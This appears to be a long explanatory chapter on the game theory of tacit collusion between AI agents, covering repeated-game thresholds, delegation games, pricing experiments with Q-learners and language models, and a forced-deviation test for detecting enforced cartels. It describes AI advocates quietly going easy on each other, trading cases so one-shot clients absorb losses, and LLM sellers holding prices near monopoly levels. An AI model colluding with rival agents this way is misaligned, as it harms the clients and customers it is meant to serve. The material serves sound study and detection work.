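Economists use four letters for the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. When both players cooperate, each gets the reward R. When both *defect*, or stop cooperating, each gets the punishment P. When only one defects, that player gets the temptation payoff T and the other gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. For the two refund advocates, cooperating means going easy on each other. Their payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

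Suppose both follow a *grim trigger* strategy. Each cooperates until the other defects once, and from then on it defects in every round. Let δ (delta) stand for the discount factor. An advocate that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). An advocate that defects today gets T now and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

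R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms that contain δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The more a defector gains today, and the milder the punishment afterward, the more patient the advocates have to be. For the refund advocates, the threshold is a discount factor of 2/4, or 0.5, which is why their truce held at 0.9 and failed at 0.2. In Gilson and Mnookin's dispute over $100, where cooperation helped the clients, it would be about 0.57. The condition is the same whether cooperation helps or harms people outside the game.

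The discount factor combines how much a later payoff is worth with how likely another round is. Agents that meet several hundred times a day lose almost nothing by waiting for the next dispute, so their discount factor depends mainly on the chance of another meeting. If that chance is always 0.5, two advocates can expect only two disputes in all, so agents at a busy refund desk would easily pass the threshold. But later rewards affect an agent only if its training or instructions make them count. If the developer scored each dispute separately, with no credit for later ones, the agent's discount factor between disputes is effectively 0, however often it meets the same opponent.

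Steady cooperation is only one of the patterns that repetition can support. The general result is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that any individually rational outcome can be a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if the players discount the future little enough. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player more than its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. A refund advocate's minimax payoff is 1, because it gets at least 1 by always fighting and its opponent can hold it to 1 by always fighting too. Any mix of the four cells in the table that gives both advocates more than 1 on average can therefore last, if they are patient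 enough. For example, both could go easy for three days out of every four and let the shoppers' advocate win everything on the fourth, which would give the shoppers' advocate an average of 3.5 and the merchants' advocate 2.25.

A threat is credible only if the punisher has a reason to carry it out. In a prisoner's dilemma the punisher has one, because constant fighting is an equilibrium. In other games, punishing can leave the punisher worse off than giving up would. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two sufficiently patient players can still sustain any individually rational outcome. After a deviation, each holds the other to its minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then they return to cooperating. A week of bitter disputes between two advocates could therefore help sustain their truce.

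The theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little. Laboratory experiments give some idea of what people do when cooperation is possible. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, in which 2,415 people made about 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, each round led to another with a known probability, which served as the discount factor. By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round where the discount factor met the threshold for sustaining mutual cooperation, against 14% where it did not. The threshold therefore matters, but about half of the people who could have sustained cooperation defected in the first round.

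One reason is that the threshold leaves out S, the payoff from cooperating alone, which matters to a player who is unsure of the opponent. Under a stricter condition, cooperating must be the best choice when the opponent is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to always defect. This requires δ to be at least (T − R + P − S) / (T − S), which is 0.6 for the refund advocates. Even in games that met the stricter condition, only 56% of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game.

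### Why the advocates need something to share

In a hypothetical dispute over $100, each advocate either presses or goes easy. If both press, each client gets $50. If only one presses, its client gets $70 and the other client gets $30. If neither presses, each client gets $45, and $10 is lost because neither advocate did the work that would have saved it, such as checking returned goods in time to resell them.

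Suppose first that each advocate's reward is its own client's result minus the other client's result, and that nothing else affects its behaviour. An advocate that wins 70 to 30 earns 40, and its opponent loses 40. An even split gives both 0. The rewards are zero-sum, and each advocate can guarantee itself at least 0 by always pressing, so both get exactly 0 in any equilibrium. Taking turns at winning does not help, because each advocate loses as much when its opponent wins as it gains from its own wins.

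The same reasoning covers every zero-sum game between two players. The players' minimax payoffs add up to zero, so no outcome can give both of them more than those payoffs, and the folk theorem yields no collusive equilibrium. More patience or more rounds would not change this. This is one advantage of training AI debaters on a reward that only one side can win.

Matching advocates' rewards exactly to their clients' interests also rules out collusion against the clients. If each advocate earns a fixed share of its client's result and bears no costs, any outcome that pays both advocates more also pays both clients more. The advocates can then both profit from cooperating only in ways that also benefit their clients, such as saving the $10 that would otherwise be wasted.

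Advocates can therefore collude against their clients only if their interests differ from their clients' and both advocates can profit from the difference. The cost of a hard fight, a fee for each round of negotiation and a bonus for each closed deal can all create such a difference. Training may also leave an agent with an unintended tendency, such as steering every conversation toward agreement. If both agents have that tendency, they will favour the same settlements even when one of the clients should have held out.

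### Ten percent of the result, less the cost of pressing

Suppose each advocate now earns 10% of what its client gets, and pressing costs it $1.50. The table shows the results, along with the rewards if the share were 30%. In each pair, the first number is for side A and the second is for side B.

| | Clients receive | Advocates earn at 10% | Advocates earn at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both press** | $50, $50 | $3.50, $3.50 | $13.50, $13.50 |
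| **Only A's advocate presses** | $70, $30 | $5.50, $3.00 | $19.50, $9.00 |
| **Neither presses** | $45, $45 | $4.50, $4.50 | $13.50, $13.50 |

At 10%, the advocates are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a single dispute, each does better by pressing, whether the other presses ($3.50 instead of $3.00) or goes easy ($5.50 instead of $4.50). But each would earn $1 more if neither pressed than if both did. With T = 5.50, R = 4.50 and P = 3.50, grim trigger can keep both advocates going easy in every dispute if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

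If their share is low enough, advocates will go easy on each other without a truce. An advocate with a 5% share earns more by going easy whatever its opponent does, because pressing adds at most $1.25 in fees and costs $1.50. This is ordinary neglect, and it would happen even between strangers in a single case. Two advocates who go easy on each other are colluding only if each could gain in the short run by pressing.

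Giving the advocates a larger stake in their clients' results can remove the gain from going easy together, but they can still gain by taking turns. With a 30% stake, an advocate earns $13.50 whether both press or neither does. If A's advocate presses and B's goes easy in one dispute, and they swap in the next, each earns $19.50 and $9.00 alternately, an average of $14.25.

When advocates take turns winning, each has to lose every second dispute on purpose. Losing costs an advocate $4.50 compared with pressing, but winning the next dispute earns it $6.00 more than mutual pressing would. Taking turns is therefore sustainable if 6.00 × δ is at least 4.50, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.75.

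Raising the share further does not remove the gain from cooperating, because the advocates can take turns losing. One of them then saves the $1.50 in each dispute, so at any share each earns an average of 75 cents more per dispute than if both pressed. A larger share only increases what an advocate gives up when it loses, which raises the discount factor needed to sustain turns from 0.25 at a share of 10% to 0.75 at 30% and 0.85 at 50%. At 10%, advocates earn slightly less by taking turns ($4.25) than by both going easy ($4.50), but turns require less patience, so advocates with a discount factor of 0.4 could sustain turns but not mutual ease.

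Taking turns may be harder to arrange than to sustain. Researchers often require 2R to exceed T + S in a prisoner's dilemma, so that alternating does not yield more than steady cooperation. The 30% share violates this condition, since 2R is 27 and T + S is 28.50. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe two experiments in which people could sustain alternation but not mutual cooperation. One produced some evidence of alternation. In the other, cooperation fell quickly after the payoffs changed, and there were only faint signs of alternation. People seem to struggle to settle who loses first when they cannot discuss it.

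### Who bears the loss

When both advocates on a 10% fee go easy, each client keeps $40.50 after the fee instead of $45. The two clients together lose $9 so that the advocates can gain $2 between them. The loss occurs in every dispute and lowers the average result, so someone with results from comparable cases in which the advocates pressed could detect it.

Trading cases does not change the average in this way. The clients' results still add up to $100 in each dispute, and over many disputes each side still averages $50. At a 30% fee, each client would have kept $35 if both advocates had pressed. By trading cases, the advocates save $1.50 in effort and move $14 from one client to the other, so the client whose turn it is to win keeps $49 and the other keeps $21.

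A company with 200 disputes wins about half of them this way and loses the rest, so it comes out roughly even. A one-shot client has no later case in which to recover a loss. If chance decided whose turn it was, her expected result would still be $50 before the fee, and on a small refund she might hardly care about the risk. On a $100,000 injury claim with the same proportions, the losing client would receive $30,000 instead of $50,000 because of where her case fell in a sequence she knew nothing about.

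The turns need not be random either. Suppose half of an advocate's disputes come from one large client that checks its results and could take its business elsewhere, and the other half come from people who will never return. The advocate risks least if it takes all its losses in the one-shot clients' disputes, because those clients have no future business to withdraw. The large client then gets $70 every time, the others get $30, and the average is still $50.

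### Measuring control and cooperation separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) generalizes this kind of problem. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The delegation game consists of two games with the same possible actions. One lists what each combination of actions is worth to the agents, and the other lists what it is worth to their principals. In the table above, the advocates' earnings make up the first game and the clients' results make up the second.

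The paper illustrates this with two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. There is a problem of control if a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the view, and a problem of cooperation if both cars take the motorway and slow each other down. Either problem can result from the agents' preferences or from a lack of skill, which gives four measures, each equal to 1 at its best.

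| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** (one agent and its principal) | How closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | How close the agent comes to the best response to what the others do |
| **Cooperation** (the agents together) | How closely the agents' preferences match one another | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium toward their highest total payoff |

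Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's alignment with its principal by putting both sets of payoffs on a common scale and calculating the distance between them. The score runs from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. When the scaling from their experiments is applied to a single dispute, the advocate with a 10% share scores about 0.75 and the one with 30% about 0.94. A larger share brings the advocate closer to its client, but the cost of pressing keeps the score below 1.

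Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose:

ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + Rem

On the left, ŵ\* is the highest average payoff the n principals could get, and ŵ is the average they get. The first term on the right is the possible loss from misaligned agents. IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i with its principal, m̂ᵢ measures how much that principal has at stake, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance.

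The square brackets contain the agents' own losses, which r converts into the principals' units. The difference w₀ − w_ε is the loss from individual mistakes, where w₀ is the agents' average payoff in the worst equilibrium between perfectly skilled agents and w_ε is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium at their actual skill level. The next term is the loss from failing to cooperate, where w\* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach and CC is their collective capability. The remainder, Rem, is zero if the conversion rate is the same for every agent and principal, or if all the agents have the same preferences.

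Sourbut and colleagues prove that good control is not enough to protect the principals. Even when each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes, the principals can lose nearly everything they had at stake in the only equilibrium. They also generated random delegation games, 25 at each setting, and found that the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures.

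The fee example shows that more cooperative agents can be worse for clients. The whole series of disputes at a 10% fee can be treated as one game, in which a strategy is a rule for what to do in every round. In the worst equilibrium for the advocates, both always press and each earns $3.50 per dispute. The best they can do is $4.50 each. If they learn to keep a truce, their collective capability rises from 0 to 1, and each client's result falls from $50 to $45. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits how large the loss can be. At a 10% fee, the alignment term alone allows a loss of about $28 per client.

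Traded cases are a bigger difficulty because the theorem concerns the principals' average. Taking turns leaves that average at $50, the highest available, so by this measure the principals lose nothing, even though one client in every dispute is $20 short. The model also gives each agent a single principal, so it cannot describe an advocate that favours its large client over its small ones. Sourbut and colleagues leave other pairings of agents and principals to future work.

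### When clients choose an agent for its effect on the other side

Clients can also try to gain an advantage through their choice of agents' preferences. According to Hadfield and Koh, economists who study bargaining often find that a principal does best with an agent who is less desperate for a deal than the principal. Clients hiring a human agent can choose only from the people available, but the designer of an AI agent can set its preferences much more freely. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying this as a "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from a deal. If two clients dividing $100 each choose an agent that refuses anything below $60, the agents cannot reach a deal.

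*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models how two parties choose negotiators. Unless the parties have identical tastes, both choose negotiators unlike themselves. One party may gain from this at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off than if they had represented themselves. These losses do not come from collusion, because the agents are doing what their clients chose them to do. A client who buys a ruthless agent for fear of a soft one can therefore lose money even when the agents do not collude.

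A tough agent changes the opponent's behaviour only if the opponent knows that it is tough. The opponent may doubt this, because the client could secretly tell the agent to accept whatever it can get. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still commit an agent. He showed that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms written only to motivate an agent or share risk with it may also commit it. For example, a client could agree to pay an AI advocate a percentage fee to encourage effort, and the other side could infer from the fee that the advocate might accept a truce.

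In an example from Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002), a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder acting alone would accept $1. An agent whose pay depends on refusing the low offer or accepting the high one would hold out for $5, so a proposer who can see the contract offers $5. If the contract is hidden, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody and gets $1. In the other, the responder usually hires a tough agent and gets the high offer, less the cost of hiring. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second more reasonable, because nobody would pay an agent just to accept $1. They assume that only the responder can hire an agent. Where everyone uses an agent to save time, hiring one would reveal much less about the agent's contract.

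An opponent that has faced the same agent in thousands of disputes has less need to see its contract, because it can predict what the agent tends to refuse. Public contracts can also help clients. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, principals can make any Pareto-optimal outcome (one where nobody can gain without someone else losing) the only equilibrium. Two honest clients could in principle use public contracts to guarantee cooperation that benefits both.

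AI agents might be able to make commitments that human agents cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that choose bargaining programs, which can respond to information about each other. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. The model does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, so they may misjudge each other and lock in incompatible demands. It considers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, which would be a main concern for an advocate with thousands of cases ahead of it.

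### Many opponents, hidden moves and a known last round

A truce is easiest to sustain when the same two advocates always meet. Suppose instead that the shoppers' advocate rotates among 20 merchants' advocates and meets each of them every twentieth dispute. An opponent it exploits must then wait 20 disputes to retaliate. If a truce requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 from one meeting to the next, it holds when the factor from one dispute to the next is 0.99, which compounds to 0.82 over 20 disputes. It fails when the factor is 0.95, which compounds to 0.36. But if the 20 opponents share a log of past disputes, any of them can retaliate in the next one, so the relevant factor is again 0.95 and the truce holds.

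Retaliation is harder to organize in a group because each member would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. For games with more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin rely on rewarding those who carry out a punishment. This works only if the players' payoffs can vary separately enough to reward one player without also rewarding the offender.

Hidden moves make a truce harder to enforce. An advocate usually sees the settlement but not how hard its opponent worked for it, and a poor settlement may reflect weak evidence. In the 10% example, suppose that pressing shows up in the settlement only half the time. Grim trigger then needs a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.5, because pressing often goes unpunished. If one peaceful dispute in ten also looks as though someone pressed, the threshold rises to 0.77, and the truce collapses after ten disputes on average. Limited punishments would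 let it resume after some fighting. Extra patience may not make up for poor information. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in which players who cannot see each other's moves fail to match what perfectly patient players could achieve, even as their discount factor approaches 1.

A known last round threatens a truce just as the end of a lawsuit threatened Able and Baker's cooperation. An operator might create one by announcing when it will replace an agent, if the replacement will not inherit the old agent's records. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that people cooperated more in games that might continue after any round than in games with a fixed end. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, a later experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no overall difference between the two, although contributions fell more from the first round to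 the last when people knew which round was last.

The argument that cooperation must unravel from the last round also requires each player to be certain what kind of player the other is. Suppose there is a small chance that the other advocate always goes easy until someone presses and then fights to the end. An ordinary advocate may then gain by keeping the truce for most of the series, because pressing early would provoke such an opponent and going easy lets it pass for one. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long enough game, even the slightest doubt of this kind can support almost any outcome that an endless game could. Which outcome it supports depends on the kind of unusual opponent the players think they might be facing. Operators seldom know exactly how a rival's agent was trained, so a published retirement date might not be enough to end a truce before the final few disputes.

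## How learning agents come to cooperate, and whether they enforce it

Two advocates with enough patience could sustain a truce once they reached one. Software agents that never negotiate would have to arrive at it by trial and error, or bring the habit from their training. Most research on whether this happens uses simulated markets, where rival sellers repeatedly set prices for the same customers. In these markets, keeping the price high corresponds to going easy on an opponent, and cutting it to fighting. The customers are outsiders who pay for any cooperation between the sellers.

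### How Q-learning works

The best-known experiments use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation, or state s, and an action a. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best-looking action from then on. After each action, the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

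new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the reward from the action, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action in s′. The discount factor is δ. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one new experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the shoppers' advocate from the refund example learns this way, and the state is what both advocates did yesterday. Its table lists the value of fighting after a peaceful day as 20. It fights and earns 5, and the merchants' advocate responds by fighting every day from then on. The shoppers' advocate can now get at most 1 a day, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The new estimate for fighting is therefore 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 14. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry drops from 20 to 19.4. If this happens often enough, the entry approaches 14, well below the 30 that a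 lasting truce is worth, and the advocate stops fighting. The table records only that fighting after a peaceful day turned out badly, and contains nothing about punishment or the opponent's plans.

An algorithm that always took the best-looking action might never find a better one, so a Q-learner sometimes acts at random, though less often over time. When two Q-learners face each other, each one's random actions disrupt what the other learns, and no general theorem guarantees that they will settle on stable strategies.

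### Pricing algorithms that punished price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learners compete in a simulated market. The main version had two sellers. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices, so each had a table of 3,375 entries. The prices ran from just below the *competitive price*, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone, to just above the *monopoly price*, which would maximise their joint profit.

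A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred actions had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings for learning and experimentation, this took 850,000 periods on average. By then the sellers were earning 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made compared with competition, depending on the settings. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

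Calvano and colleagues counted high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments lay behind them, and they found one. When one algorithm cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old price.

They also tested sellers for which punishment could not work. Algorithms with no memory cannot react to a price cut, and they earned little more than the competitive profit. As the sellers became less patient, their share of the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would alone have produced about 12%. The share rose slightly when the sellers became even less patient, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on learning.

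The result showed that a truce can emerge from trial and error, but Q-learning is too slow for most practical uses. At a refund desk with 300 disputes a day, 850,000 rounds would take almost eight years, and in the early years the advocates would act largely at random with real clients' money.

### High prices that nobody enforces

Prices can also stay high because the algorithms have learned badly. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learners chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. They held back output most when they had no memory and no concern for the future, conditions under which they could not have been deterring each other.

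*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways this can happen. An algorithm that experiments too little may never discover that undercutting is profitable. Two identical algorithms with no randomness change their prices at the same time, so neither ever observes what happens when it alone is cheaper. Something similar could happen to two advocates running the same model if they always soften and harden their positions together.

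Their own result does not depend on this kind of mistake. It concerns algorithms that limit *regret*, the difference between what a seller would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, chosen in hindsight, and what it actually earned. If the seller charged pₜ in round t, its rival charged qₜ, and u is the seller's profit, then regret after T rounds is

max over p of Σ u(p, qₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, qₜ).

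A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the rival does. The regret formula takes the rival's prices as given, so it leaves out how the rival would have reacted to a different price. An algorithm designed to meet this standard contains no explicit threat.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other then does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both earn at least a fixed fraction of what a monopolist would. This can happen even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything. The proven fraction is small, but their numerical calculations suggest prices can reach about 74% of the monopoly price.

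For example, suppose a buyer will pay up to $10 for something that costs nothing to make, and always buys from the cheaper seller. One seller charges either $4 or $10 each day, at random with equal odds. A learning seller could charge just under $4 and sell every day, earning almost $4 a day. But it learns to charge just under $10, because it then earns almost $5 a day on average, even though it sells only on the days its rival charges $10. The rival earns $2 a day on average from its $4 days. The buyer pays about $7 on average for something that full competition would have made nearly free.

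Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that this is not collusion, because collusion requires at least two sellers. In Hartline's view, only the seller with the fixed prices is behaving uncompetitively, while the other is responding as any good algorithm would. This seems right about the learner. But the other seller does depend on the learner's reaction, because if it undercut $10 every day, the learner would lower its prices too. Hartline also warns that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller who manipulates the market this way from one who just prices carelessly.

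A stricter standard is *no swap regret*. A seller meets it if, for each price it used, it could not have done better by replacing that price with some other one every time. When both sellers meet this standard, the average price falls to the competitive level, according to work by Hartline and others that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite. Many ordinary learning programs also reach competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven of them in every possible pair, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive region in 25 of the 28 pairings. One program kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself, so the outcome still depends on which program the sellers use.

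### Language models that set prices

A language model can set sensible prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of price history, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or cooperation.

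Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried. One prompt reminded agents that profit was the goal, and those agents earned close to the monopoly profit. The other told agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and those agents charged noticeably less. The first group did not need this hint, since they also answered, when asked, that a lower price would sell more.

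In the paper's latest version, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They also told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Prices hardly changed, although in theory impatience should weaken cooperation. The agents also mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before. Instructing an agent to be impatient may therefore not lower its discount factor.

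To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then returned to earlier points in the simulation, replaced the agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sellers also tended to follow each other's price changes, which the researchers considered consistent with reward and punishment.

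The results were similar in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two bidders who value an item equally should compete until almost no profit remains. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

In all these experiments the sellers ran the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four companies, with four sellers and 20 runs per combination. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

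Mixing the models did not reliably bring prices down. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same sellers, while markets that included Claude, which lowered its prices when rivals did, were less collusive. Lee also describes a study from the same year in which pairs of agents running different companies' models colluded about as much as pairs running the same model, although Keppo and colleagues (2026) found less collusion among agents that differ. Gemini gained little from leading prices up, and the Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and earned more. Prices stayed high even though Gemini seldom punished undercutting, responding to a new undercut only about one time in five.

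The information an agent receives can matter as much as the model. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved toward competitive prices.

### Testing for enforcement by forcing a deviation

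We learn more from these studies about the prices agents charged than about what would have happened if one had broken the pattern. By 2025 researchers had reported language models keeping prices high, dividing up markets and, in a study by Agrawal and colleagues, coordinating in auctions. Tran and Yu (2026) asked in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* whether the agents were enforcing these arrangements. Two sellers with the same high price might each be ready to punish a price cut, or they might be ignoring each other, and their prices would look the same in both cases until one of them made a cut.

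The *forced-deviation test* starts by copying the state of a running market, including the agents' histories and notes. In the copy, the researchers make one agent cut its price for a single period, usually by 10%. Both markets then continue. If both sellers were charging 1.81, that agent charges 1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original. Tran and Yu score a full match as 1 and no reaction as 0.

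Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the two versions of the market might differ even without a deviation. To prevent this, Tran and Yu gave both versions the same random numbers, then checked the method by running it without a deviation. The models they ran on their own servers gave identical answers in 94 to 98% of cases. The models they used through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45%, which made those measurements noisier but did not bias them.

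Even a seller interested only in this period's profit would lower its price somewhat after a rival's cut, with a score between 0.29 and 0.44, so a reaction is not always punishment. A pattern counts as enforcement only if the rival reacts more strongly than that and the cut loses money for the agent that made it. Tran and Yu calculate the loss by comparing the deviating agent's profits in the two versions, over the period of the cut and several more.

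The test also needs *placebos*, agents that cannot be colluding, such as a trader with no rival, agents told to care only about the current period, and agents trained without credit for later rewards. If a placebo produces the same result as the agent under test, strategy is probably not the cause. Fish and colleagues had found that sellers' prices tended to follow their rival's last price. One placebo, a short-sighted version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, did the same although it had no reason to punish anyone, which undermined the earlier finding as evidence of punishment.

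In another check, Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten. This changes the unit of currency but not the sellers' incentives, so a seller following an equilibrium strategy should also multiply its markup by ten. A seller that still adds half a unit to its cost is following a fixed rule.

*Positive controls* are agents known to punish, which a working test must detect. Q-learners in the pricing market responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money. Language models instructed to hold the monopoly price and punish any cut responded with a cut 1.72 times as large, and the original cut again lost money.

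### What the training rivals taught

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small open models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of rival. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%. The table gives results from one training run for each kind of rival. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The gain from the cut is expressed as a share of one period's competitive profit.

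| Rival in training | Price index | Reaction to a cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit for tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

An agent trained against copies of itself, a method called *self-play*, learned to add 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13% of the competitive profit. Within about 50 rounds of training, its price fell to roughly the competitive level. But it still added about 0.50 after the currency changed, when the competitive markup was 4.73. A copy never cheats systematically, so self-play doesn't teach the agent to connect its own price with its rival's.

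In a second simulated market, a habit of this kind earned two traders about as much as a cartel would have. Both knew what the asset was worth, and large orders moved the price against them, so they earned more together if both held back. After self-play, they earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, but neither reacted when the other deviated, and each traded the same way when alone in the market. Q-learners also traded cautiously in this market without punishing deviations. Random noise had made large orders look less profitable than they were, so the algorithms had stopped placing them.

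The tit-for-tat rival copied the agent's last price. Any cut won extra customers for one period and brought a matching cut in the next, so the agent learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. It never learned to punish, because this rival never cut first. When two such agents met, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Either could have gained by cutting its price, because the other would not have reacted, but both had learned to avoid the matching cut that the tit-for-tat rival would have made. This happened in all three training runs.

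The cheating rival cut the monopoly price by 10 to 25% in about half of the periods. Only an expensive price war could stop it from cheating, and the effect lasted ten periods. The agent never learned to start one. Instead, it learned to match the cheater's latest price, which paid off in the next period. This is tit for tat, so when two of these agents met, each matched the other's cuts in full, and a 10% cut lost money. Their prices and profits were almost the same as those of the agents trained against tit for tat, and only the forced deviation revealed the difference.

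This enforcement was fragile. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times from different random starting points, and the agents enforced high prices in four of the nine runs, two of them only narrowly. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even the agents that enforced high prices could not deter small cuts, because a cut of up to 5% was still profitable. A 20% cut lost money.

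Early in a training session, responding to a cheat with a price war would have earned the agent about one period's competitive profit more than matching the cut. But in each training run the agent tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. The training method compares a group of attempts and reinforces those that did better than average, so it can hardly reinforce a response the agent almost never tries. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with thirty times as much experience.

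Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with the war during training. The agent learned it in all four runs, but in three runs used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it.

### What models wrote and what they did

Most companies would give an existing model instructions rather than train their own. Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing market with instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, matching a 10% cut in full. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues' figures imply a similar ratio, 1.22, for the same model over longer runs.

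Most of the other models ignored their rivals, and some of their high prices came from fixating on particular numbers. When the researchers changed the currency, the price index moved in six of the seven cases they tested with their own prompt.

The agents' writing predicted their behaviour poorly. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but the open models never did, even though they mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs. In the trading market, Tran and Yu let agents send each other one message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but no agent threatened another or reacted when its partner deviated.

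Fish and colleagues' experiment with altered plans is compatible with this. A warning about price wars can lead an agent to raise its price even if its rival would never start one. If two agents both expect retaliation, prices can stay high even if neither would retaliate.

These results cover a limited range of agents. The largest model that Tran and Yu trained had 4 billion parameters, and the only leading models they tested were from OpenAI. Each deviation they forced lasted one period, so a rival that punishes only persistent cheating would appear not to punish at all.

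### From prices to disputes

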